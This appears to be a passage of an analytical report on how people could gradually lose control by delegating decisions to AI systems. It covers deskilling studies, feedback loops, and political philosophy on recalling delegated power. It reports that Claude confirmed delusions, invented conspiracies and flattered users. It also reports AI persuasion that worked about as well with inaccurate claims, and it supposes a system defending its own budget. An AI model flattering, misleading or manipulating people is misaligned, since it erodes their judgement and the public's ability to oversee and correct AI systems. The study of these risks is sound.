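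In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after it arrived, when working without it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower.

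A fall of that size would matter a great deal to patients if AI caused it, but other things also changed between the two periods the study compares. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. On days when the software was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original 28.4%. That difference could be due to chance, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

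It is also unclear whether the doctors lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues think such experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to change much in a few months, and suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated and focused without it. Attention may come back much faster than skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), offers a third reading, "skill reallocation", in which doctors who trust the software to spot polyps may spend their effort on exposing the whole bowel wall instead. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong, and they recommend regular practice with it switched off. Replying to these and other critics, three of the original researchers said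 they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

A Norwegian trial then tested the hypothesis more directly and found that doctors had neither lost nor gained skill after using AI software. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. It measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, this was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% afterwards, which was no real difference from the start once the researchers had adjusted for the patients.

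The Norwegian result is reassuring about experienced doctors, because its confidence interval for them allows for a modest decline but not one as large as the Polish estimate. However, the Norwegian measure, unlike the Polish one, ignores polyps under 5 millimetres, and a doctor who had become less attentive might miss mainly those. Three of the less experienced doctors also performed no more than 25 examinations in the last phase. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, classes the Polish finding as a "signal", meaning that it rests on a single study or on a design open to other explanations. The Norwegian trial, which is not among the review's nine main studies, weakens that signal.

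Neither study supports a confident claim that people who use AI forget how to do their jobs. But a society can lose a skill without any individual forgetting it, and studies of experienced professionals would not reveal this loss in advance. The Polish doctors had been practising for almost 28 years on average, and the Norwegians had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. Kulveit and colleagues expect "anticipatory disinvestment", in which employers and students stop investing in abilities they expect machines to take over. The imagined treasury's economists may keep their skills until they retire, but if nobody has trained to succeed them, parliament will have no one to ask about the discount rate.

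### When urgent matters crowd out important ones

Parliament might fail to use its experts even while it has them. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that this is how people will lose control. Policy myopia is the habit of dealing with visible crises while neglecting risks that build up unseen. It would explain why the imagined parliament's last successful objection saved a ferry route, since cancelling a ferry causes visible anger in a way that a mistaken discount rate in an appendix does not.

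Sahoo describes three steps. First, AI systems select information by how well it holds attention, which pushes institutions towards whatever is most dramatic. Second, analysts who work on slow problems get reassigned to emergencies or leave, so the institution gradually loses the ability to question its systems. Third, the systems keep pursuing the values people first gave them, because nobody is left who could revise those values. Each step makes further delegation look more reasonable, since the remaining humans are slow and not very good at the work.

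A simple equation represents the loss of ability. If *C* is an institution's capacity to contest the AI's recommendations and *D* is the share of decisions it delegates, then

*C* next year = *C* this year × (1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused).

When delegation is full and staff are idle, capacity falls by 17% a year, so more than half is gone after four years. In Sahoo's simulations, institutions pass the point of no return after about 18 years. Formal channels for objections and rules that reserve attention for high-impact problems delay this to about 25 years. Separate, protected budgets for prevention delay it to about 38 years.

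These figures deserve little weight. The equation has no term for hiring, training or a parliament's decision to rebuild its staff, so capacity can only fall or stay level, and the simulations could hardly have found that institutions recover by themselves. The rates are also weakly supported. Sahoo cites a psychology paper titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* as evidence that unused skills fade by 10 to 20% a month. The account is still useful because it suggests that people might intervene as often as ever but on smaller and smaller matters, which a count of vetoes would not reveal.

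### Conflict and backlash

The missing recovery term falls under a broader objection by Jedlička (2026). *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment contain only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss leads to further losses. Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes smaller harms from AI accumulating until society collapses. In both accounts, he says, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back.

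Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. His recent examples include the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike for limits on AI and hunger strikes against AI development. He thinks today's threatened workers may organise better than the Luddites did, because many are highly skilled professionals, but he also expects a counter-movement of people whose living depends on AI. People might even revolt in anticipation, before the technology arrives, and this could change the course of AI development. He calls such a break a "social singularity". He doubts that the United States, China and the European Union would all follow one path, because their institutions differ.

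He is right that backlash matters, and the ten organisations show how much. In the table they face no opposition at all. Suppose instead that protests, strikes and boycotts cost each delegating organisation

0.12 × *m* × (10 − *m*),

where *m* is the number that have delegated. The cost rises with *m* because each delegation makes more people angry. It falls with (10 − *m*) because people can strike only where they still work, and each delegation leaves fewer such places.

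The first organisation to delegate faces a cost of 1.08, and the second raises the cost to 1.92 each, both less than the 2.5 that delegating is worth. A third would raise it to 2.52, so delegation stops at two organisations out of ten, as Jedlička would predict. But if people are comfortable and notice nothing until eight have delegated, the cost is again only 1.92. None of the eight has a reason to go back, and the last two join them as the protests lose their force. If people had acted when seven had delegated, the cost of 2.52 would have made one organisation reverse course, which would have raised the cost for the others and made more of them reverse until only two were left. In this example, control is lost at the eighth delegation, although the managers who make it see little difference between it and the seventh.

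The formula is invented, and a different one would move the turning point or remove it. The example still shows that the two sides disagree less about whether people will resist than about when they will, and how much leverage they will have left. Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly breaks out, which is the bad case in the example. His history also gives his view mixed support. The Luddites mobilised but did not stop the machines, and he grants that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived.

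Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider resistance, and say that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it can exert any pressure. They could add that people in relative disempowerment would have little reason to riot, since their incomes are rising and waiting lists are short. They still believe that people can intervene to avoid this outcome, and they propose ways to do so, including limits on what AI may own or decide. A backlash could get such limits adopted. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the harder companies will try to get round it, and that a country which holds back alone may fall behind those that do not. Jedlička's divided world would not solve that problem. In the ten-organisation example, the three that stay outside an agreement do better than the seven inside it, and they harm the seven.

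His objection is stronger where people act through elections. Strikes lose their force as machines replace workers, but a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. A parliament that imposed a charge of more than 2.5 could make delegation unprofitable even after all ten organisations had delegated. This would work only if voters saw what they had lost, the treasury accepted lower revenue, and the organisations found people who could still do the work.

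## When the system also shapes what people want

A parliament can stop delegation only if enough voters want it to. In the imagined country hardly anyone objects. People may be satisfied or not paying attention, but they may also have come to want what the systems provide. Premise 3, that people will intervene less and less, would then hold even for citizens who read the whole budget, because they would find nothing to object to.

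Suppose the treasury's system closes village schools because large schools cost less per pupil. In the first year, parents protest. Thirty years later, parents have never seen a village school, and they have asked AI assistants for advice on education since their children were born. They tell pollsters that large schools are better, and each budget gives them what they ask for. They may be right. But if the systems that serve people also formed their requests, the fact that people get what they ask for doesn't show that they set society's direction.

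### Sour grapes and step counts

Wants can change without anyone trying to change them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, meaning one that has adjusted to what is possible. Because he no longer wants the grapes, keeping them from him doesn't frustrate any wish. Elster uses the fable to argue against utilitarian theories that judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. If wants adapted without limit, people would be satisfied under any policy, so their satisfaction would not help in choosing between policies.

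Some adaptation is sensible. A woman who gives up on an opera career at forty and comes to love teaching may know why she changed and think the change was wise. The fox doesn't know why he changed. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that adaptation in Elster's sense happens outside awareness, as a reaction to the pain of wanting something unreachable. The new parents resemble the fox if they prefer large schools only because there are no others.

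People can also start to want something because somebody has put a number on it. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's long European holiday with two friends who wore step-counting Fitbits. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided to rank steps so highly.

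Value capture, as Nguyen calls it, happens when people with rich and subtle values enter a setting that offers simplified, usually numerical versions of them, and the simple versions come to dominate their reasoning. Numbers have an advantage because they are clear and easy to justify to oneself and others. Nguyen objects that when "we buy our values off the rack", we outsource the continuing work of deciding exactly what we value.

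Christiano worried that automated systems would pursue reported life satisfaction when people cared about living well. Value capture would remove this mismatch by making people care about the reported score, so nobody could then complain that the system had the wrong goal.

### Models that learn from the people they advise

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from text that people have written. People ask the models for advice and act on it, and what they write and do afterwards helps train later models. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, argue that this loop could leave no independent human behaviour for the models to learn from. They distinguish it from model collapse, in which models get worse by training on machine-written text. Even a developer who filters out machine-written text cannot remove the models' influence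 from a letter that a parent wrote herself after ten years of taking the models' advice.

The loop changes what people want more when they adjust to the AI assistants faster than the assistants adjust to them. Suppose citizens want 40% of the school budget to go to village schools, while the assistants' advice implies 20%. If each year people move a tenth of the way towards the advice, and retraining moves the assistants three tenths of the way towards the people, both end up at 35%. If people move three tenths of the way and the assistants only one tenth, both end up at 25%.

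In general, let people start at *x* and the models at *m*. If people close a share *a* of the gap each year and the models close a share *b*, both settle at

(*bx* + *am*)/(*a* + *b*).

If the developers hold the models' position fixed, so that *b* is zero, the people move all the way to 20%. In all of these cases, people and models end in perfect agreement, so an observer who checked only whether policy matched public opinion would find nothing wrong.

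The result changes if people have another source of judgement. Suppose the experience of long bus rides also pulls them a tenth of the way back towards 40% each year. If the models keep learning from people, people and models both eventually return to 40%. If the developers instead hold the models at 20%, and people still move a tenth of the way towards the models each year, people settle at 30%. So the loop need not do lasting damage if people keep an independent source of judgement and the models keep learning from them. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno doubt that the independent source will survive, and parents who have never seen a village school do have less experience to judge from.

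Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno concede that such loops are not new. The printing press shaped what people thought, which shaped what was worth printing. But that loop took generations and left a partly visible record, whereas people talk to chatbots in private and the effects may build up within months. They also worry that people who treat a model's answer as neutral information may adopt values that came from its training and its developer's design decisions.

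No one knows how far this has gone. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno use "AI delegation" more narrowly than this report has used "delegation" so far. They mean adopting an AI system's recommendation, interpretation or framing in a consequential decision with little independent checking, little comparison with alternatives, or less thought than the person would otherwise have given it. Asking a chatbot for background information does not count. They say existing studies do not yet establish widespread delegation by this standard, because most measure people's intentions or self-reported use.

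There is better evidence that people who use the same models produce more similar work. In controlled studies, generative AI improved individual stories and ideas but made those of different people more alike. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno expect decisions to converge most where a few companies supply the models, the models give similar advice, and users have little access to other expertise. They don't think convergence is inevitable, because varied models or distrust of machines could weaken it.

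### Distorted judgement in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and two colleagues searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025 for people losing their own judgement. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. It is rarely clear from a transcript what someone values, so they mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. One Claude model removed conversations of negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model graded the potential for distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. They also looked for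 signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user regretting sending a message that Claude had written.

| Kind of distortion | What counted as severe potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
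| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The last column includes cases of moderate potential, so it can exceed the severe rate for actions. Mild potential was much more common, appearing in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations for each kind. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about society and culture. It appeared in under 1% of those about software, so the programmers who kept control of their plans were working in one of the safest areas.

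In some severe cases, Claude told users that ordinary coincidences proved a conspiracy against them. In others, it called a partner "toxic" or wrote romantic messages that users sent word for word. Anthropic stresses in its summary that users usually asked for such answers, accepted them with little resistance, and so gave up their judgement voluntarily.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted value judgements that were not their own. But users who had taken on false beliefs and apparently acted on them still gave above-average ratings. High approval, including in the imagined country's polls, is therefore poor evidence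 that a system has left people's judgement intact.

The ratings would be more worrying if companies trained their models to maximise them. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer and helps to train assistants. They had it choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite bad answers. Its choices did not substantially change the rate of disempowering answers. This is somewhat reassuring about this method of training, but it also means that the method does not remove the problem.

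The study has serious limits. It covers one company's product and analyses each conversation separately, so it cannot detect a person's judgement weakening over a year. The graders came within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but that may reflect a change in who gave ratings. The study also lacks a comparison with people who took their troubles to a friend or a horoscope.

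Premise 3 has a further difficulty, because Claude most often distorted beliefs by flattering users, agreeing with what they already suspected. Flattery makes people more confident in their existing views and could widen their disagreements, but it would not by itself persuade a whole country of the treasury's view of village schools.

### AI against expert persuaders

An AI system can also try to change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first reported in June 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

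The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated. The AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. Forty-three of the debaters came back after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place, and they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

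The lead disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters did. The AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation under those limits and about 37 without them. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate.

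In the fourth experiment, which involved a small amount of real money, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to professional canvassers.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations could no longer be detected after about four and a half months. One conversation evidently does little to create lasting wants, perhaps because other influences pull people back. Nobody yet knows whether the effects build up in people who talk to an assistant every day.

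A short-lived effect could still matter under a veto rule. The imagined parliament has thirty days to reject the budget, so a system that defended its own budget would need to keep public opinion on its side for only a month. The experiments did not measure how much of the effect remained after thirty days. Participants were also paid to sit through the conversation, whereas a bored voter could leave.

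### What makes an influence illegitimate

Parents, schools and newspapers also shape what people want, yet few people would say that a woman who votes as her mother taught her has lost her freedom. Anyone who objects to AI's influence therefore needs to explain how it differs. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* accepts that law, schools and markets steer people too. It places technologies on a scale from those that extend human judgement to those that carry out decisions in its place, and finds the latter most troubling because people learn to deliberate by doing it. That is a good reason to watch for lost practice, but parents rightly replace almost all of a two-year-old's judgement, so replacement alone does not make an influence illegitimate.

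One alternative is to ask whether people endorse the influence in hindsight. A pianist may be grateful to the parents who made her practise, while some of Claude's users wished they had ignored its advice. This test respects people's own judgement, but an influence can pass it by changing that judgement. The users who adopted false beliefs still approved of the conversations that encouraged those beliefs. The new parents would endorse closing the village schools for the same reason they now prefer large ones. Hindsight is better evidence when people know how they came to want something and have seen the alternative.

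Transparency supplies only part of that knowledge. It rules out trickery, which is worth doing, but people can know where an influence comes from and still have nothing to compare it with. One argument for transparency is that an influence is legitimate if it would still work on people who understood it. The fox might stop calling the grapes sour if he noticed why he had started. But Nguyen's travellers knew that they were wearing step counters, and their dinners still suffered. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

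People who hear from several sources can compare them. A child hears one thing from her parents and another from her teachers and friends, and later she can move away from all of them. A reader can buy a rival newspaper. In the school example, this independent pull brought opinion back to 40%. The same advice is more dangerous from a monopoly because that pull is missing. Having several sources helps even if nobody can identify people's "true" wants, which may not exist. However, six assistants trained in similar ways may all give the same advice. Hackenburg and colleagues add that even if every side in a dispute could use the best AI, the companies that build it could tilt the result by choosing which positions it will argue for.

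Plurality is probably the best of these tests for a whole people, because it leaves dissenters with alternatives to build on. Hindsight works better for individuals, who can compare their present life with the one they remember. Neither test would help much with a system that both shaped what people asked for and provided it. A newspaper may persuade voters to want large schools, but it does not write the school budget, and another paper can report on the bus rides. Governments that run schools already combine the two roles to some extent, which is a good reason to value independent teachers and a free press. Those safeguards would be much weaker if the same few models advised the parents, drafted the budget and reported on its results. Policy might then respond fully to what people said they wanted, but people would encounter little that might change their minds.

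### Feeling in control

Many daily AI users would reject all this because they feel AI has given them more control over their lives. Beacock, Xu and colleagues interviewed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and July 2025 for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026). Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw funded the work. The most common experience people reported was a stronger sense of agency, meaning an ability to shape their own lives.

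This feeling did more than accuracy to keep people attached to their chatbots. One participant, whom Beacock and colleagues call Rhonda, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt that chatbots had helped her leave a religious cult and fulfil more than 80% of her potential, up from 60%. If others weigh errors in the same way, seeing a system make mistakes will not necessarily lead people to supervise it more closely.

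Feeling empowered is weak evidence of actual agency, because people would probably report it even if only their confidence had grown and not their abilities. Some of the gains were real, as when a man used a chatbot to fix a door. Others are harder to check, and Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some may be illusory or may weaken people's abilities later. People with unstable lives and little support reported the largest gains. Sharma and colleagues found that distortion was more likely among vulnerable users, so the people who feel most empowered may include some of those most at risk. This is only a reason for caution, because there were just 51 participants, all of them heavy users.

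Even if all the reported gains were real, they would mostly be gains in freedom of choice or personal autonomy. Participants seldom felt more able to influence the labour market, the government or the technology itself. A German actor said of AI's effect on society, "I can't stop it." Most other participants were also sceptical about AI's effects on society, but did not plan to use it less. Their unease is evidence against the idea that their wants have already adapted, since people who had come to want whatever the systems provided would have no reason to be uneasy.

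## Whether people may hand over power and can take it back

Any of those uneasy chatbot users could stop using the app tomorrow. A country that has handed its budget, statutes and research grants to automated systems may find it harder to stop, and under premise 4 it eventually can't. One could reply that this doesn't reduce the country's freedom if its people chose it, since free people also choose who decides for them when they elect a parliament, hire a lawyer or let a surgeon operate while they are unconscious.

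### Choosing to be bound

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. He does beg, and they tighten the ropes. Few readers conclude that the crew has taken away his freedom, since they are doing what he decided when he could think clearly.

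The story is awkward for premise 4 because the ropes are useful only if he cannot undo them. Voters may know their own weaknesses too. Suppose those in the imagined country had watched every government for fifty years cut taxes before an election and close hospital wards after it. After a long and honest debate, they might decide to put the budget beyond their own control. If they could take it back at any time, they would do so just before the next election. The purpose of the arrangement would then be to remove their power to take it back, and a critic who objected would be overruling a decision the voters had made carefully.

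Thomas Hobbes offers a theory that supports this reply in *Leviathan* (1651). He calls a person the author of an act if she has the right to do it, much as she owns goods if she has the right to possess them. When she authorises someone else to act for her, the agreements he makes bind her as though she had made them herself. In the chapter *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, Hobbes extends this to a whole commonwealth. Each person agrees with all the others to treat everything the sovereign does as their own act, so a subject who accuses the sovereign of injustice is accusing herself. On this account, if the treasury's system closes the village school, the closure counts as the act of every subject, including a mother who objects to it.

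Both defences cover less than they seem to. Ulysses chose his own goal, to hear the song and get home, and his crew untied him once the ship was out of earshot. If he had ordered them never to untie him, wherever they were and whatever he said, he would have had no further say in where he went. The voters could copy what he did by passing a law that puts the budget out of reach for two parliaments and sets the date of its return. That would protect them from the next election without making premise 4 true of them.

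Authorisation, as Hobbes describes it, makes the citizens responsible for the system's budget, and it may stop them complaining that anybody has wronged them. But it doesn't make the budget depend on their judgement, as premise 1 requires. Similarly, someone who signs a power of attorney before an operation is answerable for what her brother sells on her behalf, even though she is unconscious when he sells it. Hobbes also thought the bargain worth making because the harm done by even the worst government is hardly noticeable beside the miseries of civil war. That reason doesn't apply to the imagined country, which would have a slower treasury and longer waiting lists without its systems, but not a civil war.

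### The slavery contract

John Stuart Mill argues in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law is right not to enforce a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery, an extreme private case of handing over power. He appeals to respect for choice, which might also seem to entitle people to make a bad bargain. Mill thinks society should leave a man's voluntary acts alone because his choice is evidence that what he chose suits him, or that he can at least bear it. Once he is a slave, his staying is no longer evidence of this, because he cannot leave. Mill adds that "it is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom," because the man would be using his liberty once to give up all later use of it.

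Mill knew that people give up some of their freedom all the time and could hardly live otherwise. He objected to commitments that they can never leave. Except for contracts about money, he doubted that any commitment should be impossible to withdraw from, although someone who withdraws may owe a good deal to those who relied on her. By that standard, the imagined country could reasonably sign a long contract for its treasury system and pay compensation if it left early.

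His point about evidence applies easily to a people as well as to a person. If citizens cannot leave an arrangement, the fact that they have lived under it for thirty years does not show that they want it. His point about liberty ending itself is harder to apply. A slave has nothing outside the contract, but the citizens of the imagined country keep their homes, jobs and choirs, and might say that they have hired a guardian for one part of life. This is a fair reply for each citizen, who has lost much less than a slave. It works less well for the people as a body, because they have no private life as a body and can do nothing as a people once they can no longer decide things together.

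In another respect the case against the handover is stronger than the case against the slave's contract, because a majority that votes to hand over a country gives up the freedom of everyone else in the country as well as its own. Mill's presumption in favour of free choice covers acts that concern only the person who chooses. He denies that it covers what a person decides on someone else's behalf, even if he claims that the other person's business is really his.

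The remedy for a slavery contract does not carry over to a handover of power. A court can free a man who has sold himself into slavery by refusing to enforce the contract. If the imagined country's highest court declared the handover void, the treasury's system might still be the only way to pay the nurses that week. Mill gives a good reason to think that a people cannot rightfully bind itself for ever, but premise 4 concerns what the people can still do in practice, which depends on how they set up the arrangement.

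### Hobbes's sleeping king

In *De Cive* (1642), Hobbes explains when a people that appoints a ruler keeps its power and when it loses it. He argues that a king can give an order at any moment because he is one man, but a people can act only when it meets. A people therefore holds supreme power only as long as it has a known day and place for meeting, because without them it is a crowd, and nobody can tell what a crowd has decided.

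Hobbes distinguishes four arrangements in which a people elects a ruler for a limited time, such as the ruler's lifetime. He compares each to the case of a king without an heir who entrusts his authority to a deputy and goes to sleep.

| When the people may next meet | The king in the same position | Who holds supreme power |
|---|---|---|
| They arrange nothing and go home | He never wakes | The ruler, who may also name his successor |
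| On a fixed day after the ruler's death | He wakes in the morning and takes his authority back | The people |
| On fixed days during the ruler's term | He can wake in the night and dismiss the deputy | The people |
| Only when the ruler permits it | He cannot wake until the deputy agrees | The ruler |

If the people hand power to a ruler and go home without arranging to meet after his death, no citizen has a better right than any other to call them together again. The ruler ought to prevent chaos after his death by fixing a meeting or naming an heir, whichever he chooses. If the people have already fixed a day to meet after his death, they recover their power without doing anything new, because they never gave it away and the ruler only had the use of it, as a tenant has the use of a house.

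If they can also meet during his term, he is only their chief officer, and they may dismiss him early. Hobbes thinks it makes no sense to say that an assembly holds command, and stands ready to use it, but may not. His example is Rome, where the people appointed Fabius dictator and then gave his deputy Minucius equal power. (Minucius soon led his troops into a trap that Hannibal had set, and Fabius had to rescue him. A people can have the power of recall and use it badly.)

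The people lose power most quickly when they can meet only with the ruler's permission. Hobbes thinks that even a ruler's promise to summon them every spring is worthless, because the body that received the promise no longer exists. He compares such a people to a king who loses his power and his life at the same time.

A ruler is the people's servant, even if he rules for life, as long as they can resume power without his permission. If they can't, he is their master, even if his term is only a year. How well he governs and how wide his powers are make no difference.

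### What waking up would take

By law, the imagined country's parliament meets every year without needing the system's permission, and it can vote down the budget or repeal the law that set the system up. By Hobbes's reasoning, these fixed meetings during the ruler's term make the system the people's officer. But a fixed day and place were enough for Hobbes because the citizens who met could do the rest themselves. They could learn from one another what had happened, choose a new ruler by a show of hands and outnumber the old one if he objected. In an automated state, citizens would have to assemble, find out what the system was doing, agree on an alternative and put it into effect, and they could fail at any of these steps while keeping all their legal rights.

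People trying to take back power from machines would probably find assembling the easiest part. A parliament needs little more than a building and a calendar to meet, and people can still gather in a town square. They would be more vulnerable if the systems they had handed power to also kept the electoral roll, scheduled the votes and carried most of the messages between citizens.

It is harder for members of parliament to inform themselves. If they can find out what the budget does only by asking the system that wrote it, they are close to the king who wakes only when his deputy lets him. Even if the system answers every question truthfully, they will not ask about a discount rate that they don't know is there. A second system from an independent supplier would help a good deal, because members would still need help but could get it from outside the system that holds the power they want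 back.

Parliament can make a real decision about the budget only if it has an alternative, because nurses still have to be paid if it votes no. Suppose that at the start, officials would need 2 months to take the budget back from the system, and the country could get by for 12 months by repeating last year's payments. Each year, the time officials need grows by a month as experienced staff retire, and the time the country can get by shrinks by half a month as more payments come to need daily adjustment. After *t* years, officials need 2 + *t* months and have 12 − *t*/2. These are equal when *t* is 6⅔, so during the seventh year the country loses the ability to switch the system off and cope. This happens without parliament passing a law to give up that ability, and the budget is approved as usual that year.

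If the country trained enough officials to keep the takeover time at 6 months, it would keep this ability until the twelfth year, and if it also stopped the period of grace from shrinking, it would keep the ability indefinitely. Even after the crossing point, the country could leave the system running for ten years while it trained people to replace it, or take back one ministry at a time. On these assumptions, the country has lost the power to recall the system quickly, but premise 4 holds in full only if something also prevents it from gradually regaining that power.

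The most likely obstacle to taking power back is enforcement. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes warns that a sovereign's powers depend on one another. If a king gives away command of the army, his courts become useless because nobody will carry out their judgments, and if he gives away the power to raise money, his army becomes useless too. Hobbes adds in the same chapter that such a grant is void unless the king also renounces sovereignty itself. He is describing both a legal right to take power back and the practical ability to do so, and a ruler can have the first without the second. Parliament, for example, could keep the right to repeal all its delegations but be unable to enforce a repeal.

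Mill wrote that the Czar of Russia could send any official to Siberia but could not govern without the officials as a body, or against their will. They could veto any decree by not carrying it out. Mill thought revolutions often changed little for the same reason, since the new ruler gave orders to the same bureaucracy and nobody else could do its work. He believed that Americans, by contrast, could improvise a government out of any group of citizens. He thought that the better a bureaucracy was at attracting all the able people in a country, the more complete everyone's bondage would be, including the bureaucrats' own.

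The comparison with Russia needs correcting because the Czar's officials had interests to protect, while the five premises do not assume that the machines have any. An obedient system would carry out a decree to replace it and might even train the people who took over. It would be odd to say that people had lost the power of recall merely because they needed the system's help.

This objection shows that premise 4 does not follow from dependence alone, but it has two limits. First, people would have to know that the system would obey such an order, and the only sure way to find out is to give the order now and then. Second, even if an obedient system has no interests of its own, the people around it do. The company that runs it would lose its largest contract, and a treasury that draws most of its revenue from AI profits would lose income. They could delay a handover by citing trade secrets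 or saying that the new staff were not yet ready, much as the Czar's officials delayed his decrees.

### When silence counts as consent

If parliament could still take the power back and does not, its members may simply be content. Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *The Social Contract* (1762) gives the classic account of when this inference is fair. According to its chapter *That Sovereignty Is Inalienable*, a people can transmit its power but not its will. It can say that it now wants what a certain man wants, but not that it will want whatever he wants tomorrow. If it promises simply to obey, it stops being a people. Hobbes also thinks that complete submission has this effect, but he regards the transfer as valid, while Rousseau thinks it absurd.

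Rousseau still allows a ruler's commands to pass for the people's will if the people are free to oppose them and do not. In *The Death of the Body Politic* he applies the same idea to laws. The people confirm a law each day they leave it in force when they could repeal it, and he thinks this is why citizens are right to respect old laws. By this reasoning, the treasury's system would have more authority in its thirtieth year than in its first.

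People's silence counts as consent only if they are free to oppose. In *How to Check the Usurpations of Government*, Rousseau describes a ruler who forbids assemblies in the name of public order, then uses "a silence he does not allow to be broken" to claim the support of everyone who is too frightened to speak. His example is the decemvirs, ten Roman officials who were elected for a year, kept on for a second, and then tried to stay in power by forbidding the popular assemblies to meet.

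On a narrow reading, the imagined country's silence passes the test because nobody there forbids anything. On a wider reading it may fail, because people who cannot understand or replace the budget are not free to oppose it in any useful sense. *The Fact of Fiction* (2023), a chapter in a volume edited by Atanassow, Bartscherer and Bateman, supports the wider reading. It distinguishes tacit consent from acquiescence, which also covers people who do not resist because they have been suppressed or cannot organise. The chapter discusses a complaint by Alexis de Tocqueville, the French observer of American democracy, about those who treat the silence of peoples as the national will and infer a right to command from the fact that people obey.

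Rousseau wanted the people to assemble on fixed dates without needing a summons, so that a ruler who prevented an assembly would openly be breaking the law. At the start of each assembly, the people would vote separately on whether to keep the present form of government and whether to leave its current officials in charge. In *How the Sovereign Authority Maintains Itself*, he adds that the people should meet more often the stronger the government is, and that the government's authority is suspended while they are assembled.

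These votes would put the delegation under an approval rule, even if each year's budget stayed under a veto rule. The system could act by default for, say, five years, but would then need a new vote to continue. This would solve the problem of silence without requiring parliament to read ten thousand decisions. It would not protect people who had no alternative to vote for. They would probably say yes each time, as tired programmers do to permission requests, and their votes would be recorded as free endorsements.

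### How long a people can sleep

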